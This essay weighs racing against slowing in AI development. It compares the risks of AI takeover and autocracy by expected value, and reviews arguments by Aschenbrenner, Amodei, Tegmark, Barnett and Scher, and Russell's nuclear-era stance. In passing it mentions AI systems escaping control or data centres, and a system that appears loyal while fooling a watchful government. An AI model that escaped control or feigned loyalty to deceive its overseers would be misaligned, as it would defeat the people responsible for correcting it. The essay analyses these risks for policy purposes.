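Sometimes the ranking alone is enough to choose a strategy. If slowing down lowered the risk of takeover by more percentage points than it raised the risk of autocracy, everyone who thinks takeover is worse should favor it, no matter how much worse they think takeover is.

Game theorists often use only the order in which players rank outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two states payoffs from 0 to 4 for racing or holding back, and caution against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. Order is enough if each combination of choices leads to a known result. But when both states race, the result is a gamble between victory, defeat and catastrophe, and where that gamble ranks depends on how bad the catastrophe is.

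Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a state a payoff of 1 if both states race and 0 if it alone holds back, so racing is the best reply to a rival that races. They note in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this possibility aside. If extinction is bad enough, the payoff when both race falls below 0, and holding back becomes the best reply even to a rival that races. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

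### Changing the assumptions

The next table uses the same probabilities as the first example, except in the last row, where a tenth of the free futures that follow racing become dictatorships at home.

| Assumption | *a* | *t* | Racing | Slowing | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy is worse than an empty world | −0.4 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | Racing |
| Takeover leaves people fairly well off | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | Racing |
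| The winning democracy may turn autocratic | 0.4 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.76 | Slowing |

If autocracy is worth −0.4, adding 15 points of autocracy risk lowers expected value by 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.21. Slowing down could not make up for that even if it removed the entire 20% risk of takeover. In the second row, takeover is again better than autocracy, this time because the AI systems treat people tolerably. Whenever takeover is better than autocracy, the trade-off ratio is below 1, so to be worthwhile, slowing down has to remove more points of takeover risk than it adds of autocracy risk.

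The last row matters because many arguments for racing assume that a democracy will stay democratic after it wins. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that so much power might corrupt the winners and erode the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

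When *a* is 0.4 and only racing carries a risk that the winner turns autocratic, slowing becomes better once that risk is just over 2%. If free futures are equally likely to turn autocratic under both strategies, the risk has to reach about 24%. So the result depends on whether racing concentrates power at home more than slowing does. In the table's last row, racing leads to autocracy of one kind or the other 12.5% of the time. In that case, slowing adds only 7.5 points of autocracy risk and removes 8 points of takeover risk, so it is the better strategy for anyone who thinks takeover is worse than autocracy.

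### What the rival does

The example also assumes that the rival keeps going when the democracy slows down. An article in Lawfare compares the contest to a footrace that both runners can agree to cancel, so that neither gets the prize or the punishment. If both states slow down equally, *dA* may be close to zero, and slowing down is then better for anyone who prefers a free future to a takeover.

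*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states that each either race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and uncontrolled AI −*C*. In the simple model's terms, *a* is 1 − *W* and *t* is −*C*, although these values reflect a state's interests, not humanity's. The paper lets *C* exceed 1, so losing control can harm a state more than winning benefits it. Racing carries a 15% chance that the winner's AI escapes control, and pausing removes that risk.

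Their formulas reduce to comparing the same trade-off ratio with a threshold. Suppose the two states are equally capable and a small lead usually decides the winner. A state should then join a rival's pause if its ratio is above about 2.6, but pause while the rival races only if its ratio is above about 9.9. A state with a ratio of 5 should do whatever it expects the rival to do. Two governments with identical values could therefore both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other.

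Thinking that a rival's rule would be less bad doesn't always favour slowing down. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models an agreement to restrict AI that either of two powers could break in order to race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and either defeat or catastrophe 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state does better on average by breaking the agreement only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie consider it a major limitation that the model makes defeat as bad as catastrophe, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI.

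If defeat is worth 0.6 instead, the threshold falls from 74% to about 57%, and breaking the agreement becomes more tempting. In the first example, a higher value for the rival's autocracy favoured slowing, because slowing made a rival's victory more likely. In Aarne and Petrie's model it favours racing, because a state risks defeat by starting a race. To choose a strategy, we therefore need to know both how bad the rival's rule would be and which strategy makes it more likely.

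### What one combined figure hides

Surveys often ask for a single probability that covers several disasters, as AI Impacts did with extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". If we count the rival's permanent autocracy as disempowerment, the chance of disaster in the first example is 25% with racing and 32% with slowing. Those totals favour racing, but they treat the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who puts *a* at 0.6 would choose the worse strategy by relying on the totals.

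The takeover figure may combine different futures. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a comfortable life under AI rule is worth 0.5. If 90% of takeovers end in extinction, *t* averages 0.05, and slowing is better when *a* is above 0.49. If only 10% do, *t* averages 0.45, and *a* has to be above 0.71. The chances of takeover are 20% and 12% in both cases, but a person who puts *a* at 0.6 should slow down if 90% of takeovers end in extinction and race if only 10% do.

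Models of the race have the same problem. Roussel and colleagues support their 15% figure with surveys that asked about different things, including human extinction, outcomes about as bad as extinction, and "bad or extremely bad" results of AI. They acknowledge that these studies are very uncertain, but even a precise total would not show how much of the 15% was the risk of extinction.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use one cost, *c*, for misaligned AI, new weapons of mass destruction and instability between great powers. In their basic model, the first country to build AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one has a chance *x* of finishing first. Accelerating is each country's best choice, whatever the other does, when

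*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c*

This shows how a larger prize encourages racing. But someone who thinks a great war with survivors is half as bad as extinction needs a higher *c* than someone who thinks it is a hundredth as bad, and the model gives no way to work out either figure.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separately rate four broad strategies as low, medium or high risk for loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. A coordinated halt gets a medium rating for lock-in and low ratings for the rest, and no other strategy has a lower rating for any of these risks. If these ratings are right, people can disagree about which disaster is worst and still agree that a halt is the safest strategy. Their dispute would then be about whether the ratings are accurate and whether governments could carry out a halt.

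### Objections to the calculation

Freedom and survival may have no common scale. Jaspers would not rank totalitarian rule against extinction, and someone who agrees with him may find it meaningless to ask whether autocracy is worth 0.4 or 0.6. But people can use the rule without an exact number. A person who finds any figure from 0.5 to 0.8 reasonable should slow down in the first example, because that whole range is above 0.47. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, the calculation gives no answer, and that person has good reason to look for a strategy that lowers both risks. Someone who rejects every number cannot use the rule, though their government still has to choose.

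The probabilities are also guesses, and small changes in them matter. The break-even value of *a* is 0.47 if slowing removes 8 points of takeover risk, 0.20 if it removes 12, and 0.73 if it removes only 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the probabilities depend on the strategy, since a country that races may convince its rival to race too. An estimate that leaves out this reaction will make racing look better than it is.

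Officials who refuse to estimate the probabilities still act as if certain estimates were true, and writing those estimates down lets other people challenge them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that ignoring warnings about AI would be foolish even for someone who thinks they are probably wrong. This is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it applies to a permanent autocracy as well as to a takeover, so it does not by itself favour slowing down.

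Others object that some acts are wrong regardless of their expected value. A government might have no right to expose people in other countries to a 20% chance of takeover by racing, even if racing has the higher expected value. People who hold this view can still use the rule if they first exclude the strategies they consider impermissible and then compare the rest. But they have to decide how much risk is too much, because slowing down also exposes everyone to a 12% chance of takeover, and an absolute ban on such risks would exclude both strategies.

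A less absolute view is that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose the democracy's own AI would cause any takeover, and someone gives double weight to harm that a government causes. The benefit of slowing down is then 0.16 instead of 0.08, which exceeds the loss of 0.15 × (1 − *a*) even if autocracy is worth nothing. People who hold this view can therefore favour slowing down even if they think a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction.

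Finally, people may choose their ranking to fit a strategy they already favour. A company that wants fewer regulations benefits if officials believe that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and compare it to earlier cases in which groups exaggerated foreign threats when they had privileged information and something to gain. Advocates of slowing down could also fit their ranking to their strategy. Barnett and Scher, who produced the ratings that make a halt look safest, work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt.

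A person's motives are a reason to check each of their numbers separately, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Mateusz divides the case for racing into four claims: that AI could give a superpower decisive control over the world, that American control would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough, and that racing would still be its best option after rivals react. Only the second claim is mainly about values, so evidence about China's plans or the speed of AI progress should not change anyone's view of it.

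People can also check whether they apply their values consistently. An official who values the rival's autocracy at 0.1 to justify racing should have a good reason to value a permanent dictatorship at home much higher. If the official values both at 0.1, a chance of just over 8% that the winning democracy turns autocratic is enough to make slowing the better strategy in the first example, assuming slowing carries no such risk.

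## Whether to favour one state's dominance

Some people who fear AI takeover and some who fear dictatorship support the same strategy, which is for the United States, alone or with other democracies, to build superintelligent AI first and stay well ahead of China. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The first state with superintelligent AI may gain decisive power over all the others.
2. A future led by the Chinese government would be much worse than one led by the United States or a group of democracies.
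3. A state with a large lead can spend part of it on making its AI safe, but a state in a close race can't.
4. Therefore the United States and its allies should secure a large lead.

The claim about a Chinese-led future is the only premise that ranks outcomes, and the others are predictions. Someone who thinks AI takeover is far worse than Chinese rule can still accept the conclusion, because if a large lead makes AI safer, it lowers the risk of both takeover and Chinese rule.

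### Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

The investor Marc Andreessen stated the ranking most bluntly, writing on the website of his firm, a16z, that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance in the technology and the West would not. He wanted the West to respond as Ronald Reagan had to the Soviet Union, and Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023) quotes his slogan, "We win, they lose." Earlier in the essay he dismissed the idea that AI would kill people, so his ranking didn't depend on how bad a takeover would be, and someone who gives takeover a 10% chance can't simply adopt it.

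Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes both dangers seriously in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He illustrates the power of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading state might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines or producing thousands of interceptors for each missile.

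He fears what a dictator would do with such power, because robot police would never refuse an order and AI systems could test every citizen for disloyalty. He adds that he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes.

Aschenbrenner also expects the period in which AI rapidly improves itself to be very dangerous. The leading state might need to stop for six months during this period to work on safety. It could do so if it had a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead it would rush ahead for fear of China. He thinks a treaty between equals would be too easy to break, so he wants the United States to wait until it is clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. Under the deal, China would accept limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

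In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. More and more countries would join, until even the coalition's worst adversaries were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democratic triumph at the end of the Cold War.

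Aschenbrenner would leave a defeated Chinese government alone at home, while Amodei also wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. This difference matters because a government that expects to survive defeat has less reason to fight.

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranked the human actors he feared most: the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), then democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He admitted that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. He would ease the tension by denying China chips, which would give democracies a few years' buffer to build AI more carefully.

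His company has made the same case. In December 2025 its representative Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its model on the answers of a better one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper contrasts this future with one in which authoritarian governments set the rules.

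### How the argument reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies then used those fears. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would put American firms behind Chinese ones. Military contractors cited China when asking for more AI spending, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. After ChatGPT's release the next month, several officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner a permanent advantage.

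Many people who made the argument stood to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website that Andreessen's firm paid for claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. After publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. These interests make the argument's popularity in Washington weak evidence for it, though they don't show that it is wrong. Aschenbrenner may have invested in what he believed, and Anthropic supports export controls that some of the industry opposes.

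The Trump administration still spoke of an AI race but changed what winning meant. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by announcing a race for "global dominance", yet several of its AI policy officials doubted that AGI was close. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Under that definition, selling chips to China can count as progress, and the administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Amodei thinks winning means having much more powerful AI than China, and he compares the sales to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons. A politician who promises to win the race may therefore not accept the argument for a decisive lead.

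### Whether a lead would be decisive

Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Modern states have an even greater advantage over the people of North Sentinel Island, who live with Stone Age tools and attack anyone who lands, but cannot change how the islanders live by means those states would accept. Superior strength did let the American army defeat Iraq's easily in the 1991 Gulf War and again in 2003, but the United States then could not make Iraq the country it wanted. A lead in AI might likewise let a state win a war without giving it control of what came next.

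Aschenbrenner could reply that occupations fail because the occupier runs out of soldiers and patience, and that an occupier with robot police would run out of neither. This is plausible, but a government that used such police to hold down a foreign population would impose the kind of rule that the American lead was supposed to prevent.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, doubts that the race has a finish line. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that software is much harder to guard than fissile material. By his account, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened export controls. He also thinks military advantage depends on deploying AI. The American military can take more than a year to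 certify a model for its most sensitive work, so a lead of a few months could vanish before soldiers had the better system.

Amodei answers that a small lead may grow because AI can help design its successors. Atomic bombs did not design better bombs, so the nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to how long an AI monopoly would last. Nobody knows whether this effect will be strong enough to preserve a lead despite theft and imitation. If it isn't, the argument for racing is much weaker, but so is the reason to fear a Chinese lead, since China could not keep a decisive advantage either.

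### How bad a Chinese-led future would be

Suppose a future led by the United States is worth 70, one led by China 60, and an AI takeover 0. If racing raises the American chance of leading from 50% to 70%, the average value rises from 65 to 67. An added takeover risk of about 3 percentage points would cancel that gain. If the Chinese-led future is worth only 20, racing raises the average from 45 to 55 and remains worthwhile up to an added risk of about 18 points. Someone who wants to race despite a serious risk of takeover therefore has to believe that Chinese leadership would be much worse than American leadership.

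An Australian writer who supports the American side examined whether that support was only cultural loyalty. The writer took a broadly utilitarian view and concluded that people in a future dominated by the CCP would probably have fairly high welfare. The writer argued that governments repress people largely because they fear losing power, so one that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent. Superintelligent planning could also avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation, which caused a famine. The persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans is terrible, but the writer thought it would account for a small part of the value of a future with trillions of people.

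The writer held these views tentatively and conceded that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control. Free speech that can't change anything may also be worth little. Anyone who values democracy or human rights beyond their effects on welfare should rate this future much lower.

The writer still favoured an American lead because it seemed more likely to allow further moral progress. In recent centuries people have come to take the interests of women, minorities and animals more seriously, and the writer believed that most of these changes began in the West. If the best futures depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, a society that allows open argument is more likely to find them. A few party leaders with permanent power might give people comfortable lives but miss most of the good that was possible.

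This reasoning resembles the argument in *Better Futures* that a tolerable dictatorship could waste most of the future, so people who reject that argument have less reason to accept this one. One critic added that many people in the West also believe in eternal punishment, though the survey on hell described earlier found that support for creating a hell was higher among people in China than among people in the United States.

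Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is a liberal democracy, which suggests that the problem with Chinese dominance is one-party rule and not Chinese culture. The same objection would therefore apply to an American government that escaped democratic control.

### The view from other countries

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, challenges the assumption that AGI controlled by the US government would be better than AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. The writer asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each.

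Several respondents focused more on institutions than on national character. The United States has courts, a free press, non-profit organisations and voters who could resist a reckless project or an attempt to seize power. Its regular elections could also change the direction of its politics several times before anything became permanent. One person recalled how Chinese officials suppressed information about the origins of Covid-19, and feared they would also hide early signs of danger from AI. Another replied that the leading laboratories publish little in any country.

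Others disagreed about which country would share the gains from AI. One thought China was more likely to distribute them equally, because American wages had lagged behind productivity. Another pointed out that Xi Jinping opposes generous welfare payments, which he thinks encourage laziness.

Another reply questioned whether people ever choose between American AI and Chinese AI. In practice, an official might choose between China having AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and 3 to 6 months after. Someone who thought the two governments equally bad could still care about the size of that lead, mainly because of what the extra months would do for safety.

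In June 2026 a writer from another country allied with the United States argued that China might be better at preventing a takeover, because a government obsessed with keeping power has a strong reason to stop an AI system that might take it away. The writer noted that China had held back purchases of H200 chips even after the United States allowed them, and had publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The writer expected China to lose the race, but concluded that a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one.

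These facts show that China has priorities besides speed, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead. It may be refusing American chips in order to build up its own chip industry, and a country may behave differently when it is close to winning. Its officials might also hide problems from their superiors, as Soviet officials did before and after the Chernobyl disaster, a comparison the writer also made. A government that watches for disloyal AI could still be fooled by a system that appears loyal.

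The case for trusting America more on safety is also incomplete. China has fewer groups that study the loss of control over AI, and its laboratories publish less about how they would prevent it. But one commenter on the post about American and Chinese AGI cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction.

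The Australian and the June 2026 writer disagree partly because they consider different dangers. Comparing the two governments' values matters only if the winner can control its AI. If there is an 80% chance that AI escapes control whoever builds it, even a large difference between an American and a Chinese future matters only in the other 20% of cases.

### Whether racing makes uncontrolled AI the winner

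*The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed, whatever a person's ethical or geopolitical preferences. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to get ahead. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides "lose massively if either one crosses the finish line", whereas in an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser.

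Tegmark makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that whoever builds superintelligence in a race will lose control of it. If that is nearly certain, even a very low opinion of the Chinese government can't justify racing, because the winner would almost certainly not get to apply its values. If the chance of losing control is 20%, people who think very badly of Chinese rule could still choose to race.

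The other claim is that Western racing makes China race. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for AI, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading useful applications through the economy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and its government has not pooled computing power for a single large project. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies want to build AGI, and the government may change its mind as AI improves. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that it would do so once it understood what was at stake.

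If he is right, American restraint would not keep China out of the race for long. But American announcements could help push China into the race if it is still undecided. When the Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that its opening line made it harder to argue for safety in China. This is only one person's account, but the race could plausibly escalate this way.

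Amodei's main reply is that stopping is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that powerful AI is simple enough to build that someone will build it, and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would continue. Tegmark has described a camp within AI safety that reasons from inevitability in this way. Amodei can also reply that his plan gains time by slowing China down, while Tegmark's objection applies most strongly to a plan that depends on both sides developing AI as fast as possible.

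### What safety would cost the American lead

Some advocates of racing oppose safety rules because the rules might let China catch up. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the size of this effect. Alexander considers laws that make the largest companies publish safety plans, test for dangerous abilities, report serious problems and protect whistleblowers. He thinks these would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. If American companies can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2% increase in cost would reduce this to about 9.8 times.

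Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If equal multiples of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, we can convert each cost into time:

*time lost = original lead × log(factor by which the advantage shrinks) ÷ log(10)*

The table applies this formula to his figures. He offers the 10% costs as pessimistic possibilities. The last row uses an estimate he cites of how much sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage.

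| Change | Remaining advantage | Time lost from a lead of 12–24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Safety rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 2–4 weeks |
| Ten separate measures each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5–10 months |
| The United States sells China advanced chips | About 2 times | 8–17 months |

Alexander therefore finds it odd that some people attack safety rules as a gift to China while supporting chip exports. He adds that safety rules could even strengthen the American lead, because rules that stop an AI system from escaping a data centre also make the system harder for spies to steal.

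Alexander's estimate shows that modest rules would use up little of the American lead, but not that they would be enough. The six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thinks might be necessary would use up a quarter to a half of a 12–24 month lead. If the gap between the best models is only two or three months, as Graylin believes, the United States could not pause that long and stay ahead. The two estimates measure different things, since Alexander's is based on computing power and Graylin's on the performance of released models. Anthropic blames smuggling and distillation for much of China's ability to keep up. Graylin doubts that copying explains it, because so many of the world's AI researchers come from China.

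Even a large lead over China helps only if the leader uses it for safety. An American company two years ahead of every Chinese company may be only two weeks ahead of another American one, so without laws that apply to both, they might just use the extra time to race each other. The June 2026 writer noted that American laboratories had ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic had since dropped a pledge not to train new systems without adequate safeguards. Amodei would manage competition between Western companies through laws that apply to all of them, but he says American policymakers have largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation his plan requires.

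### What a losing rival might do

Aschenbrenner accepts that the race could lead to war. At first each side would have "tremendous" incentives to strike, because it would have only a short time to destroy the other's data centres before the other became unbeatable. He thinks a large American lead would make war less likely, since China would see that it couldn't win and would negotiate.

But a government's reaction depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. Suppose a losing government values keeping its position at 1, and an attack has a 20% chance of saving that position but otherwise leaves the government with nothing. The expected value of attacking is then 0.2. A government that expects to stay in power at home after losing might value defeat at 0.6, so it would not attack. If it expects to be overthrown and values defeat at 0.1, attacking is the better option.

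Chinese leaders have reasons to expect the worse kind of defeat. Aschenbrenner promises not to interfere, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he says the race will decide "whether the CCP survives". Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He also describes, but doesn't fully endorse, the view that people can't accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Even a sincere American promise might not reassure China, because once the United States had overwhelming power, nobody could make it keep its word.

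*The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that Mateusz cites, argues that this danger follows from the assumptions behind the race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and rival governments understand this, they have a strong reason to stop one another from getting it. Supporters of racing can't easily claim that the advantage would be decisive and also expect the loser to accept defeat calmly. They could argue that export controls have slowed China for years without causing a war. That is some comfort, but it doesn't show how a government would react if its rival seemed about to win.

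### A seizure of power inside the leading state

A democracy's victory would protect freedom only if it stayed a democracy. Amodei ranks democratic governments second on his list of threats because AI could remove their need for other people's cooperation. A president who wants to use the army against citizens now needs thousands of soldiers to obey, but with autonomous weapons a handful of people might be enough. Amodei compares AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

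He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their enemies. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda by governments at home, and have bodies outside the executive oversee autonomous weapons. But he sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI, so his plan depends on these limits holding while a government gains extraordinary power during an emergency.

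Permanent American leadership could also weaken Aschenbrenner's case for democracy, which is that free societies experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. If one country or coalition dominated the world indefinitely, no outside competitor could show that it had gone wrong. If it became a dictatorship, there might be no freer country left to influence its leaders.

It is also unclear whether a coalition would share power. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. People in allied democracies had no vote on that decision. Someone in France or Japan who supports a coalition of democracies should ask whether its members would have any control over the AI, or only access to it for as long as the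 United States allowed.

### Russell's atomic ultimatum

Bertrand Russell used much of the same reasoning about the atomic bomb. After August 1945 the United States was the only country that had it, and Russell expected that once the Soviet Union built its own, the two countries would eventually fight a war that destroyed civilisation. He wanted an international authority to control all atomic weapons. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued repeatedly that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept such an authority while the American monopoly lasted, and should threaten war if the Soviets refused.

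Russell expected Stalin to give in, but he knew a threat might have to be carried out. In a private letter of May 1948 he granted that Soviet troops might overrun western Europe and that the destruction would be terrible, but still thought the war would be worth fighting. When newspapers reported a speech he gave that November as a call to attack, he protested that they had misunderstood him. In the 1950s he denied that he had ever supported a preventive war. In a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted that he had, and said he did not repent of it.

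The United States never made the threat. In 1946 it offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous atomic materials and inspect every country, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. The negotiations failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, which its scientists had built with the help of spies.

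The monopoly was also less decisive than it looked. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his atomic programme. An ultimatum might have started a war that the United States could not win quickly. The later war that Russell wanted to prevent has not happened, though that may be partly luck.

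Aschenbrenner and Amodei draw more encouraging lessons from the nuclear age. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States led the creation of a system that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, and Amodei compares his offer of shared benefits to Atoms for Peace, an American programme that helped other countries use nuclear energy. But Atoms for Peace began in 1953 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, both after the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. American and Soviet diplomats drafted much of the treaty together. These successes are better evidence for bargaining between armed rivals than for terms set by a state that nobody can challenge.

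Between 1948 and 1958, Russell's ranking of possible futures changed less than his strategy. At both times he most feared a war between two powers with large nuclear arsenals. In 1948 this fear led him to support threatening the Soviet Union, because he thought civilisation could survive a war with it. By 1958 he thought such a war might kill everyone, and he would rather have had the West disarm alone and submit to the Soviet Union than risk the end of humanity.

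## Strategies that refuse the race

Russell was willing to let one side quit the arms race unilaterally. Most people who oppose a race to superintelligent AI want instead to make sure that nobody wins it. Some want governments to stop together. Others want rivals to threaten one another's projects, or want to limit what any leader can do with AI, or want to make the world harder to attack. Each approach reduces some dangers but increases another.

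### An enforced international halt

Barnett and Scher, who rated four strategies for their risks, favour a worldwide halt. They compare it with three alternatives. In a "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and then controls AI development everywhere, much as Aschenbrenner proposed. In a "Light-Touch" world, private companies carry on roughly as they do now. Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival states keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They rate the strategies as follows:

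| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

If governments won't agree to a halt, someone who thinks AI takeover is the worst disaster should prefer sabotage to Light-Touch, and someone who thinks a great war is the worst should prefer Light-Touch.

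Barnett and Scher's case for a halt depends more on what they predict than on how they rank outcomes. They expect the first superintelligence to be misaligned and to kill everyone, so they think a Chinese victory would be about as bad as an American one. Someone who expects alignment to be easy has much less reason to want a halt, even if they agree that extinction would be the worst outcome.

Because few governments want to stop now, Barnett and Scher first want them to build an "Off Switch", the legal powers, technical tools and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments might use it to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped, then pause development for months or years, and finally impose a moratorium that could last decades. They would enforce a halt mainly by controlling computer chips. Training advanced AI takes thousands of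 specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from only a few suppliers.

A lead over China would also help this plan. With a large lead, the United States could pause alone and use the time to negotiate, but with a small one it would probably need China to pause at the same time.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They describe its numerical limits as guesses that need further study. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) summarises the institute's proposal as putting all the expensive chips that train and run large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

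A halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI, such as cures for diseases. Yudkowsky has suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, so many people now alive might not live to see them. Anyone who cares mainly about present people should count this as a serious drawback, but those more concerned with the long-run future will think it small if the delay makes extinction less likely.

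### What Yudkowsky wrote about nuclear war

In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The EA Forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces the most disputed passages. Yudkowsky wanted diplomats to state openly that stopping AI from wiping out humanity is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop such training. He also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

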